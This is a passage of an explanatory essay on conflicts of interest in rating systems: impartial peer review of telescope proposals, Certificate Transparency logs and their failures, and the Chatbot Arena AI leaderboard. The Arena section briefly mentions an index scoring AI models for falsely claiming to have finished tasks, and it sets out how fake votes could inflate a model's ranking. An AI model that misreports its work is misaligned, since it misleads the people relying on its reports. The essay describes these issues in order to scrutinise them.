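|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is a candidate and at least one other person is a voter | 7 | Ann | 3 |
| Ann is a voter and Ben is a candidate | 4 | Ben | 1 |
| Ann and Ben are voters and at least one other person is a candidate | 3 | Carl or Dee | 0 |
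| All four are candidates, or all four are voters | 2 | Drawn at random | 1 on average |

The winner has 27/16 votes on average, or about 1.69, which is 56% of Ann's three votes and well above the guaranteed 25%. But the prize also has a one-in-four chance of going to Carl or Dee, who received no votes.

*Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) raised the guarantee from a quarter to a half by counting more of the votes. Its rule puts the participants in a random order and makes the first one the provisional leader. Each newcomer takes over if they have at least as many votes as the current leader. The newcomer's total counts votes from everyone earlier in the order except the current leader, and the leader's total counts votes from everyone who came before the leader. A person's vote counts only once that person can no longer win, so the rule is impartial.

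With the same four astronomers, Ann wins unless she comes first in the order, in which case Ben wins. The winner's average rises to 2.5 votes.

No impartial rule can guarantee that the winner will have, on average, more than half as many votes as the candidate with the most. If Ann and Ben vote for each other, at least one of them, say Ben, has no more than an even chance of winning. If Ben then withdraws his vote, his chance stays the same, because under an impartial rule his own vote cannot affect it, even though he is now the only person with any votes.

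Such examples depend on very few votes being cast. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) proved that Fischer and Klimm's rule guarantees two thirds of the maximum if everyone must vote for exactly one other person. *Impartial Selection with Additive Approximation Guarantees* (2019) reported that other random rules come close to the maximum when the favourite has many votes.

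### Prizes without a lottery

A scientific academy might be reluctant to award its medal partly by coin toss. In *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, Holzman and Moulin (2013) studied rules that award a single prize without using chance, when everyone must nominate one other person. They proved that no impartial rule of this kind can guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that a person nominated by everyone else wins.

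One of their own rules shows the difficulty. A default winner is named in advance, and that person's vote is not counted. Anyone else needs a majority to win. If nobody gets one, the default winner receives the prize, even with no nominations.

A second prize can help. *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), a survey of this research, describes a rule that also rewards a runner-up who voted for the leader and lost by one vote. In the example above, Ben would get a prize without having to switch his vote away from Ann. A rule of this kind meets both of Holzman and Moulin's conditions when there are at least four participants.

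Observatories award time to many proposals, so choosing impartially sacrifices much less quality than it would with a single winner. Alon and colleagues showed that randomly splitting candidates into several groups gets closer to the best possible result as the number of winners grows. ALMA could, for example, divide its proposals into two halves at random, have the applicants in each half rank the other half's proposals, and give each half the same number of places, so that no reviewer could affect their own chances.

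The drawback of dividing the proposals into halves is that one half may contain more of the best ones. With 1,600 proposals and about 230 winners, a random division would on average put five or six too many of the top 230 in one half, and the same number of weaker proposals from the other half would win in their place. This error seems small compared with the disagreement between reviewers. Merrifield and Saari's original scheme is deliberately not impartial, as Fischer and Klimm point out, because the bonus makes an applicant's success depend on their own rankings. ALMA's isn't impartial either, since applicants rank proposals that compete with theirs.

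### Favours, carelessness and repeat entries

An impartial rule stops people from gaining by lying on their own, but two friends can still help each other. Under the random split, Ann and Ben could agree beforehand to vote for each other, which helps whenever one becomes a voter and the other a candidate. Alon and colleagues proved that a rule that also prevents such pairs from gaining can do little better than a lottery. With 100 participants and one prize, it can't guarantee a winner with more than 1/99 of the votes that the most popular participant received.

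Anonymity makes favours harder to arrange. In *Cooperation between Referees and Authors Increases Peer Review Accuracy*, members of six laboratories at Johns Hopkins University played a game in which they solved problems and reviewed one another's answers. Under open review, each answer a player accepted raised the chance that others would accept that player's next answer by about 2%, though this result was barely statistically significant. There was no such effect under closed review. But cooperation can also improve reviewing, as the title suggests. ALMA and ESO conceal the names of applicants and reviewers, and ESO minimises the overlap between reviewers' batches of proposals, but friends can still tell each other what they have submitted.

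Impartiality also gives reviewers no reason to review carefully. In 2025, ALMA asked reviewers to judge comments by others who had read the same proposals, and they rated 10% of the comments as low quality. Each applicant receives ten reviews, so at that rate about 65% of applicants would get at least one poor review. Merrifield and Saari's bonus would reward effort, but it would break impartiality and might discourage reviewers from backing an unusual idea.

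Reviewers can easily save effort by using AI, but ALMA tells them in its code of conduct to avoid using generative AI to evaluate or rank proposals. ALMA is less strict with applicants, who may use it to help write proposals if they take full responsibility for the content.

An astronomer who submits several proposals has more chances to win telescope time and, by reviewing more proposals, more influence over rivals. ESO requires ten reviews per proposal, so an astronomer with two proposals judges 20 others. Merrifield and Saari expected the extra work to discourage people from submitting too many proposals. ALMA also assigns ten reviews per proposal but stops at 30 per reviewer (ALMA, 2025). This limits one person's influence, but it also means a fourth proposal adds no reviewing work.

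If the split is random, someone with an entry in each half can use each one to vote for the other, so the observatory would have to put both entries in the same half. ESO could do this because it requires every member of a proposing team to have a user profile. It would be much harder where anyone can create new identities, as in some registries of AI agents.

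## Certificate Transparency, where certificate issuers run the public record of their own conduct

Some of the companies that issue web security certificates also run the public logs that outsiders use to catch issuers' mistakes. Astronomers who rank rival proposals, by contrast, don't keep the observatory's records. Outsiders can check the certificate logs without trusting whoever runs them, which they can't do with Yelp's review filter.

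A web certificate ties a website's name to a cryptographic key. When a browser connects to google.com, the server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching secret key. The browser checks that an organisation on its built-in list signed the certificate, and only then sends anything private. These organisations are the issuers, known as certificate authorities. Before signing, an issuer is supposed to check that whoever asked for the certificate controls the name on it.

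A certificate is therefore a kind of rating with a single grade, and websites choose their issuer much as borrowers choose a rating agency. But a browser will generally accept any listed issuer's certificate for any site, so a careless issuer endangers even websites that have never dealt with it, whereas a lenient rating agency misleads only people who rely on the bonds it rates.

### The certificate that Google never saw

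In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer that browsers around the world trusted. *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's final report on the break-in (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the first false certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July. By the end of the month it had revoked more than 300 false certificates (declared them invalid before they expired), according to Fox-IT's *Interim Report*. It believed it had contained the problem.

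It had missed a certificate that covered every address ending in google.com. For weeks, somebody used the certificate to pose as Google and intercept traffic, almost entirely in Iran. Fox-IT counted 298,140 internet addresses among the victims, but cautioned that this is only a rough guide to the number of people. The attack came to light on 28 August, when someone posted the certificate publicly.

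Google had no routine way to discover the certificate, because an attacker would show it only to the victims. DigiNotar's own records were little help either, because the intruder had taken over the servers that stored them and tampered with the records. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others that were missing from the records.

Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) recounts that the attack helped motivate Certificate Transparency. Under this system, issuers enter their certificates in transparency logs, which are public, append-only records designed so that outsiders can detect deletion or alteration. The logs don't stop an issuer from signing a false certificate, but the owner of google.com can search them for certificates naming that domain and object to any it did not request.

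### Who runs the logs

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, was spending almost $1 million a year on cloud services for its logs by 2025, and *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) says the cost had kept many organisations from running a log. Google's Chrome browser recognised eight log operators in October 2025, according to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025). Several of them, including Let's Encrypt and the large commercial issuer DigiCert, also issued certificates.

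These companies have a stake in what the logs contain. A browser can stop trusting an issuer that signs false certificates, and an issuer that no browser trusts has little to sell. An issuer that ran the only log would be tempted to leave out its worst mistakes.

Google has the most roles. It issues certificates, runs logs and makes Chrome, and it decides which issuers Chrome trusts and which logs Chrome accepts. *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (Wilson, 2025) confirms that Firefox, Mozilla's competing browser, also uses Chrome's list of logs. Google's choice of logs therefore affects people who don't use Chrome.

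### Eight certificates and three hashes

Suppose a log holds eight certificates, numbered 1 to 8. The operator calculates a hash of each one. It joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which produces four new hashes. It repeats the process to get two hashes, and then one. This final hash, called the root, depends on all eight certificates.

| Level | Certificates that each hash covers |
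|---|---|
| Root | 1–8 |
| Second level | 1–4, 5–8 |
| Third level | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| Bottom level | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

The operator then signs and publishes a summary that gives the number of entries and the root. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a standard from the body that develops internet protocols, calls this summary a signed tree head.

To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: the one for certificate 4, the one for 1–2 and the one for 5–8. The reader already has certificate 3 and does the rest:

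1. Hash certificate 3 and combine the result with hash 4 to get hash 3–4.
2. Combine hash 1–2 with hash 3–4 to get hash 1–4.
3. Combine hash 1–4 with hash 5–8 to get the root, and compare it with the root in the signed summary.

If the two roots match, the certificate is in the log. An operator that had left it out would have to find hashes that led to the same root, which is not feasible.

The proof grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size, so a log with 2³⁰ entries (about 1.07 billion) needs a proof of 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 960 bytes. By contrast, Aas reports that each of Let's Encrypt's older logs, which covered six months of certificates, took up 7 to 10 terabytes.

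A second kind of proof shows that the operator has left the older entries alone, which a proof of inclusion doesn't show. Suppose a reader kept the signed summary from when the log had only six certificates. The root at that time combined hash 1–4 with hash 5–6. The operator now supplies those two hashes and hash 7–8. The reader combines the first two and checks the result against the old root. The reader then combines 5–6 with 7–8, combines that result with 1–4, and checks it against the new root. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged. If the operator had deleted certificate 2 or replaced it with a backdated one, hash 1–4 would have changed, and no set of hashes could produce both roots.

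These commitments bind even an operator that wants to correct an innocent error. In June 2021, one bit flipped in a DigiCert log called Yeti 2022, probably because of faulty hardware or a cosmic ray. The researcher Andrew Ayer runs a program that downloads every log and recalculates its roots. It raised an alert because the root it calculated differed from the signed one. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) describes how Ayer traced the fault to one hash among more than 65 million. DigiCert could neither construct a certificate to match the wrong hash nor take back the summary it had signed, and the log accepted no more certificates.

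### A promise inside each certificate

When browsers load a page, they normally look for signed promises in the certificate rather than request these proofs. To get the promises, the issuer sends a near-final version of the certificate to several logs. In the original design, each log replied at once with a signed promise to add the entry within a fixed time, usually 24 hours. The issuer then puts the promises into the finished certificate.

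Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires promises from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days, and from three for a longer one. At least two of the logs must have different operators. Chrome rejects certificates that don't meet these rules, so a certificate that an issuer keeps out of the logs is almost useless to an ordinary website.

A log can sign a promise to add a certificate and never add it, so a promise is weaker than proof that the certificate was added. In March 2021, Chrome began checking whether logs kept their promises, according to Ristić (2022), in *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy*. In March 2025, those checks produced regular reports of broken promises by two of DigiCert's logs.

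Google had already warned DigiCert on 17 March that its logs were missing their deadlines, but the engineers who investigated reported no major problem. In a public mailing-list discussion, *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025), the company explained that the database for its Nessie 2025 log had about half the capacity it needed, and that staff took no action on the automatic alerts until 31 March. By then, certificates that the log had accepted were missing from its tree. DigiCert blamed "alert fatigue", gaps in training and the lack of clear responsibility.

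Nessie 2025 and two other DigiCert logs were finished. A fourth, Yeti 2025, developed errors that DigiCert could not repair, and *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced its retirement in July. Most websites did not have to do anything. Chrome still counts a retired log's older promises towards the required number, as long as the certificate also has one from a log in good standing.

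DigiCert also issues certificates, so it could have a motive to hide an embarrassing one. Nothing suggests that it used the overloaded database to do this, and DigiCert itself recommended retiring Nessie. Nobody has to establish whether the loss was deliberate, though, because a log that loses entries is unfit for use whatever the reason, and a certificate that works in Chrome should also be in a log that another company runs.

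### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest operator can pass all these tests and still hide a certificate by keeping two trees, which is known as a split view. Suppose entry 5 in one tree is a false certificate for google.com, and entry 5 in the other is a genuine certificate for a flower shop. The operator shows the first tree to its victim and the second to everyone else, including Google. Both trees have valid proofs of inclusion, and both can grow without changing their older entries.

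However, the operator has to sign both roots. Two signed summaries with the same number of entries and different roots prove that it broke the rules, so readers can expose it by comparing the summaries they receive, which engineers call gossip. Ayer had set up a tool for this by 2017, according to the newsletter Feisty Duck. But an attacker who controls the victim's internet connection may be able to block the comparison too.

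Outside witnesses offer stronger protection. A witness countersigns a log's summary only after checking that it extends the last one the witness signed, and the reader's software rejects a summary with too few countersignatures. Suppose a log has five witnesses and the software requires three countersignatures. Two conflicting summaries would need six between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. If the software required four, at least three dishonest witnesses would have to sign both.

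The stricter rule would stall the log whenever two of the five witnesses were offline. The calculation also assumes that the witnesses are independent. A company that ran three of them under different names could approve both versions under the three-signature rule.

Chrome's current policy relies on the rule about different operators and does not require witnesses. An issuer could hide a certificate in a log it runs, but the certificate also needs a promise from another operator's log, where it would be visible unless that operator was cheating too.

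Until April 2022, one of the promises had to come from a log run by Google. O'Brien (2022) announced in *Chrome CT Policy Update* that they could now come from any two operators. Ristić explains that Google had imposed the old condition when few other organisations ran logs. The condition gave Google a copy of each certificate that Chrome would accept, but made every issuer depend on a single company.

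The current rule also has gaps. Chrome counts two operators as different if they have separate entries in Google's list, so someone at Google has to notice if two operators share an owner. A copy of Chrome also stops enforcing the logging rules if it goes 70 days without an updated list of logs.

Accidents have caused far more trouble than fraud. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log. Four logs signed conflicting summaries, which Ayer traces to a reused key, a botched recovery and a test system that an operator had connected to live data. None of the listed causes is an operator's attempt to hide a certificate. That is reassuring, but a split view aimed at a handful of victims is the failure a public count is most likely to miss.

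### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015, a Symantec brand called Thawte approved a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) reported four days later, in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*, that Google had found it in the logs. Chrome had only begun requiring issuers to log certificates that January, and only for a premium class that involved extra checks on the customer.

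Symantec investigated and reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the five organisations whose names they used. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google then found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

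The practice went back to April 2009, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*. It had continued for more than six years when Google discovered it, within nine months of the first logging requirement. Symantec dismissed three employees.

Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, which gave outsiders more certificates to search. In January 2017, Ayer searched the public logs for certificates containing the words "test" or "example" and found about 270 suspicious ones from several issuers. Symantec's own account, *Issue T*, attributes 127 of them to CrossCert, a partner company that was approving certificates on Symantec's behalf.

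The logs could show that these certificates existed, but not how Symantec had supervised the people who approved them. A further investigation established that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about security weaknesses at those organisations. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) cites this pattern as the reason for ending Chrome's trust in the company's systems.

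In April 2018, Chrome began rejecting Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016, and that October it began rejecting the rest. Firefox followed a similar timetable. Full logging had begun on the cut-off date, so the certificates that browsers accepted longest were those that outsiders had the best chance of inspecting. Symantec agreed to sell the business to DigiCert.

Twenty-one months passed between Ayer's search and the final step. The browser makers wanted to give the issuer's customers time to replace their certificates, since those who didn't would see visitors turned away. A larger issuer has more customers who would be hurt this way, so it can expect a slower punishment.

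Who imposes the penalty also matters. Google found the first certificate, demanded the explanations and imposed the penalty through its own browser. It now competes with other issuers, so a similar decision today could benefit its own business. Public scrutiny restrained Google in Symantec's case: anyone could inspect the certificates, the debate took place on public mailing lists, and Mozilla examined the failures as well. Mozilla's list of those failures is fairly even-handed, and Mozilla judged some of them to be minor.

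### Twelve certificates in plain sight

Logs can hold evidence for a long time before anyone acts on it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the numeric address 1.1.1.1 that looks up website addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian issuer called Fina signed 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not respond until September 2025, about 18 months after the first.

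Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the certificates, because it runs logs itself and has a service that warns customers about unexpected certificates for their domains. But that service did not send warnings about certificates for numeric addresses. Cloudflare also had not turned on warnings for all of its own domains, because it owned too many for staff to review every warning by hand. Two outsiders reported the certificates directly, but staff mishandled both reports. A message to a public mailing list finally reached the right team.

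Cloudflare found no evidence that anybody had misused the certificates. Fina said it had entered the wrong address during internal tests and had kept the secret keys under its control before destroying them, which Cloudflare could not verify. Fina had revoked five of the 12 certificates within about half an hour of issuing them, but one remained valid for more than three months.

Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple devices did not, which limited the danger. About nine hours after Cloudflare contacted it, Microsoft said it was blocking the certificates. Cloudflare could identify them as unauthorised, but it needed Microsoft to stop Windows computers from accepting them.

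Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". Unlike browsers, most programs that use services such as 1.1.1.1 do not require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left these out of the logs and they would still have worked in those programs.

A log proves that an issuer signed a certificate for a particular name and that the log recorded it, but not that the issuer was right to sign. Only Cloudflare knew for certain that it had not asked for Fina's certificates, just as only Google could be sure about Symantec's. The owner of each name therefore has to watch the logs or find someone else to do it.

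Few domain owners could check the logs alone. ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search*, a commercial search service, counts 127.4 billion entries across the logs it covers, 84 of which are active. Search services make it practical to check the logs, but most owners then have to trust the service to report everything relevant. An owner who suspects a gap can compare several services, since they all draw on the same public logs.

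An issuer can also follow the usual procedure and still certify the wrong party. In 2026, hijackers took over domains under the country codes of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. Anyone who controls a domain's address records can usually pass an issuer's automatic ownership test. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) reports that Chrome blocked the unauthorised certificates and used the logs to find others that affected more organisations. The owners still had to find out whether someone had taken over their domains, and Google urged them to monitor the logs for every domain they own, including minor ones.

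### Certificates that carry their own proof

The logs have had to change because the number of certificates has grown fast. According to Aas, by 2025 Let's Encrypt was issuing more certificates in a day than had existed in 2013. The original logs kept their entries in huge databases, which were expensive to run and slow to download. A newer design stores the tree in ordinary files of up to 256 elements each, which other computers can easily copy.

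The new logs also add a certificate to the tree before issuing a promise of inclusion, so they can't build up a backlog of unfulfilled promises as DigiCert's did. Ayer estimates that this change, along with simpler storage and better protection against configuration errors, would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its last old-style logs on 28 February 2026. Chrome at first required every certificate to carry a promise from at least one old-style log, in case the new software proved unreliable. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping that requirement in November 2025, and Chrome's current policy no longer includes it.

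Google has also closed a loophole that let issuers leave a certificate out of the logs if they did not mind Chrome rejecting it. From 15 June 2026, Chrome's rules require the issuers it trusts to log every public certificate. DigiCert said it would start two weeks early and include its test certificates. The rule would not have helped with Fina, because Chrome did not trust that issuer.

A bigger redesign is under way because quantum computers may one day break the signatures certificates use now. The replacement signatures are much larger, so they would slow down connections and make logs take up more storage. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft standard, addresses this by combining issuing and logging. Each issuer keeps a log of everything it issues. A certificate consists of an entry in that log, a proof that the entry is included, the issuer's signature on the state of the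 log, and countersignatures from outside parties that check how the log operates.

The browser would then receive proof that the certificate has been logged, instead of the current promise that it will be. An issuer also couldn't sign a certificate and log it later, because the certificate wouldn't exist without the log entry.

Google announced Chrome's programme for the new certificates in February in *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026). The trade publication SecurityBrief reports that Google plans to launch them publicly with help from organisations that already had a usable log in Chrome, and to create a separate list of trusted issuers for them. Ristić's *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (2026) puts the target for regular use at roughly the end of 2027. Some log operators are also becoming issuers. Cloudflare, for example, is building a certificate authority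 for the new system (*Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates*, 2026).

The draft gives issuers more responsibility for the record than they have now. Today, an issuer needs promises from at least two log operators. Under the draft, it keeps its own log, as DigiNotar kept its own files in 2011, and outsiders must supply the protection that DigiNotar's files lacked. If outsiders hold full copies, an intruder who wipes the issuer's servers can't destroy the evidence. But the draft makes keeping copies optional, and countersignatures offer much less protection if the issuer also controls the organisations that provide them. Browser makers will have to judge which organisations are independent enough, and Google will have to make that judgement for Chrome while also issuing certificates.

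## Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that depends on the companies it ranks

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. The company that runs it sells testing services to the companies whose models it ranks. Google has several stakes in web certificates, but anyone can download and check the certificate logs, whereas outsiders can check much less of the record behind Chatbot Arena.

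A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, and two unnamed AI models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer or calls a tie, and then sees the models' names. Each contest is called a battle. The founders explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they wanted fresh questions from real users, because a fixed list of questions can leak into the data that companies use to train their models.

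The site converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and video games. If model A's score is *d* points above model B's, the chance that a voter prefers A is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A computer then finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes. Suppose A wins 640 of 1,000 battles against B, with no ties. The best-fitting gap between their scores is 400 × log₁₀(640/360), or 100 points. If B's score is 50 points above C's, then A's is 150 points above C's, and A should beat C about 70% of the time, even if A and C have never battled.

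### From a university project to a $3.1 billion company

LMSYS, a research group with members from Berkeley and four other universities, launched the Chatbot Arena site in May 2023. Its first ranking, published in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), covered nine models and used about 4,700 votes. By June 2026 visitors had cast 82 million votes, according to the investment research firm Sacra.

The project became a company, LMArena, in April 2025, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). The next month the company raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* (Bort, 2026). In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion and shortened its name to Arena. SiliconANGLE (2026) names the University of California's investment arm as one of the two lead investors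 in that round. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion in a round led by Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Since September 2025, Arena has sold a service called AI Evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Customers get a detailed analysis of how models perform, based on feedback from the site's visitors, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Annualised revenue rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million in June. Sacra reports that customers pay more as they run more battles and collect more votes.

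This resembles the issuer-pays arrangement in credit ratings, with two differences. Visitors rather than Arena's staff judge the answers, and Arena's published policy mentions no charge for a place on the leaderboard. But Arena decides which models appear, how often, and which results it publishes. It also has a reason not to limit testing. The policy doesn't make clear whether private tests of unreleased models are part of what companies pay for.

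Arena described itself in October as the neutral third party that the world needs, according to IT之家. On the same day, it launched an Alignment Index, which scores models on faults such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models came near the top. Arena now ranks its potential customers' models on honesty as well as on how much people like them.

### A study by one of the ranked companies

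*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed criticism of the leaderboard. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a Canadian AI company with models on the leaderboard, so they had a stake too, which they disclosed. In November 2024 Cohere had asked the site's organisers why one of its models appeared in so few battles. It learned in the discussions that followed that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model at once.

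The researchers combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Because the published records left out private tests, the researchers also wrote a program that visited the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025. It asked each pair of models "Who are you?" and then an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. The site discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the visits should not have affected the ranking.

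In 5,864 battles, the researchers found 64 private models they could link to a developer. Meta had 27, all tested before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for questions about images. Google had ten and Amazon seven. Asking a model who made it is an imperfect method, because some of LMArena's own experimental systems replied that they were ChatGPT. The researchers had to identify those systems by their codenames.

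### What a company gains by testing 50 versions

LMArena published scores only for models that the public could use. A company could therefore test many versions, release the one with the best score, and leave no public trace of the others. This is a form of ratings shopping in which the company chooses among scores from one rater instead of choosing among raters. Singh and colleagues suspect that this practice had gone on for some time. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model led the next day.

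LMArena and the researchers disagreed about how much a company gains this way. According to LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the study claimed a boost of more than 100 points. LMArena objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the researchers had only drawn random numbers from a bell curve whose width they chose. In the revised paper, the researchers simulate battles, fit the Bradley-Terry model, and get a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions, though one summary box still gives 100 points for ten versions. LMArena simulated 50 identical copies of a model with 3,000 votes each and got a gain of about 11 points.

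Most of the gap between 11 and 50 arises because the two sides counted different things. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6.3 points. By the same arithmetic as for the credit raters, the highest of 50 independent measurements is on average 2.25 standard deviations too high. The table compares identical copies with versions that differ in quality. The spread of 20 points is an illustrative figure from the paper, not a measurement.

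| Average result of picking the best of 50 | Identical copies | Versions with a true spread (standard deviation) of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of the winning score over the average version | 14 points | 47 points |
| Part that is luck | 14 points | 4 points |
| Part that reflects voters' real preference | 0 points | 43 points |

Singh and colleagues give about 18 and 56 points for these two cases, because they use an approximation that runs high.

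LMArena was right that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes arrive, and that most of a large gain has to come from a version that voters actually prefer. It also argued that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But the 43 points in the last row don't shrink with new votes, and a company that tests only one version doesn't get them. A weaker company that tests 50 versions can therefore rank above a stronger one that tests only one. The model voters prefer may also not be the best for other purposes.

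Cohere also tried this on the real site. It submitted two identical copies of a small model without telling LMArena, and they scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena complained that the researchers had left out the margins of error, which were around 20 points either way and overlapped. The revised paper includes them.

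The 17-point gap between the identical copies could easily be noise, as LMArena said. That doesn't refute the study, because a company can exploit noise by keeping the copy that scored 1,069 and discarding the one that scored 1,052. With only two copies, though, the average benefit would be about six points.

A private test is also a poor guide if the company then releases a different model. In April 2025, LMArena acknowledged that the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. It then added the downloadable version and released more than 2,000 battle results for public inspection.

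### Whether the rules were public

Singh and colleagues called the private testing of multiple versions an unstated policy. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, when LMSYS (2024) published it. The software developer Willison (2024) quoted the relevant passage that April. The passage allowed companies to test unreleased models anonymously but did not mention testing several versions of one model.

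LMArena partly conceded the point by promising, in the same reply, to state explicitly that companies could test multiple variants. That statement appears in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as revised in mid-2025. Private testing was therefore public knowledge, but a small laboratory reading that passage would not have learned that it could enter 27 versions and publish only one.

The charge of favouritism is harder to settle. LMArena said that any developer could submit as many models as it had capacity for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere had never tested privately before the study, and the four private models it entered on the main leaderboard were part of the researchers' experiments. The researchers found no private models from academic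 laboratories. The evidence shows that companies used private testing unequally, but it doesn't show that LMArena turned anyone away.

### Who gets the votes and the questions

Each battle also gives a company data. A developer that runs its own model sees every question the site sends to that model, while one that relies on an outside host could ask LMArena for only 20% of the data on its models. Companies also receive more questions when they enter more models. Cohere's share of the questions rose from 5.9% with one private version to 19.4% with three.

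Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. LMArena disputed a different figure, the 8.8% share that the original paper gave for open-source models, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The paper had counted only models with fully open licences, while LMArena also counted open-weight models such as Llama, which anyone can download but which come with restrictions on use. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's number. The estimates for OpenAI and Google did not change.

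Some models also appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each took part in 34% of the battles the researchers saw, while the figure for Reka, a small company, never exceeded 3.3%. These numbers are rough because the first two come from samples of 152 and 100 battles, and a company with many models has more chances to record a high figure. LMArena explained in a post marking the site's second anniversary that visitors want frequent access to the best and newest models. That fits the OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, which had come out the day before its busiest day. The Google model was unreleased and codenamed enigma.

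Arena says it weights votes so that differences in how often models appear don't bias the scores. Even if this works perfectly, the models that appear most often still get the most data.

To test how much the data help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, varying only how much of the training material came from Chatbot Arena. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its contests against one of Meta's Llama models, while the copy trained with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The second copy scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test, so the data had improved its performance in these contests but not its general ability. LMArena objected that the contests used 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. The objection is fair, and the experiment doesn't show how many places a company would gain on the real leaderboard. But the questions came from Chatbot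 Arena, and earlier work had found that results on them correlate closely with its rankings.

### Models that stopped appearing

Over about seven weeks in March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer, but LMArena's official list of retired models had 47 names. 88% to 89% of open models had disappeared, compared with 80% of closed ones.

Retiring a model can distort the scores because the questions change over time. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 24% to 44%. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would keep a score based mostly on English. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models while the type of question gradually changed. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of the four. They invented the models' strengths, so the simulation shows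 that the problem can occur but doesn't show that it has changed the real ranking.

LMArena accepted the complaint about transparency and promised to mark retired models. It has kept a public list since June 2025.

### Fake votes

Singh and colleagues cite three studies of fake votes, which they did not investigate themselves. Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can easily work out which model wrote an answer and vote accordingly. In *Challenges in trustworthy human evaluation of chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) also concluded that dishonest voters could push a model up the ranking, as did Min and colleagues (2025).

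Under the formula, new models are most exposed because they have few votes. Suppose a model has won half its battles against opponents of equal strength, and an attacker adds 100 false wins. The model's score rises by about 32 points if it had 1,000 votes, 11 points if it had 3,000 and one point if it had 30,000. The attacker can't choose which models appear, so if the target is in one battle out of ten, the attacker needs about 1,000 battles to cast those 100 votes.

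The site uses Google's reCAPTCHA to detect bots, limits the number of votes from one internet address and looks for suspicious users. LMArena says it doesn't count votes from visitors who already know the models' names. In mid-2025 the company was planning statistical checks and optional user accounts, which would make Sybil identities harder to create. Despite the earlier defences, Cohere's researchers collected thousands of battles with an automated browser, although the site would have thrown out their votes.

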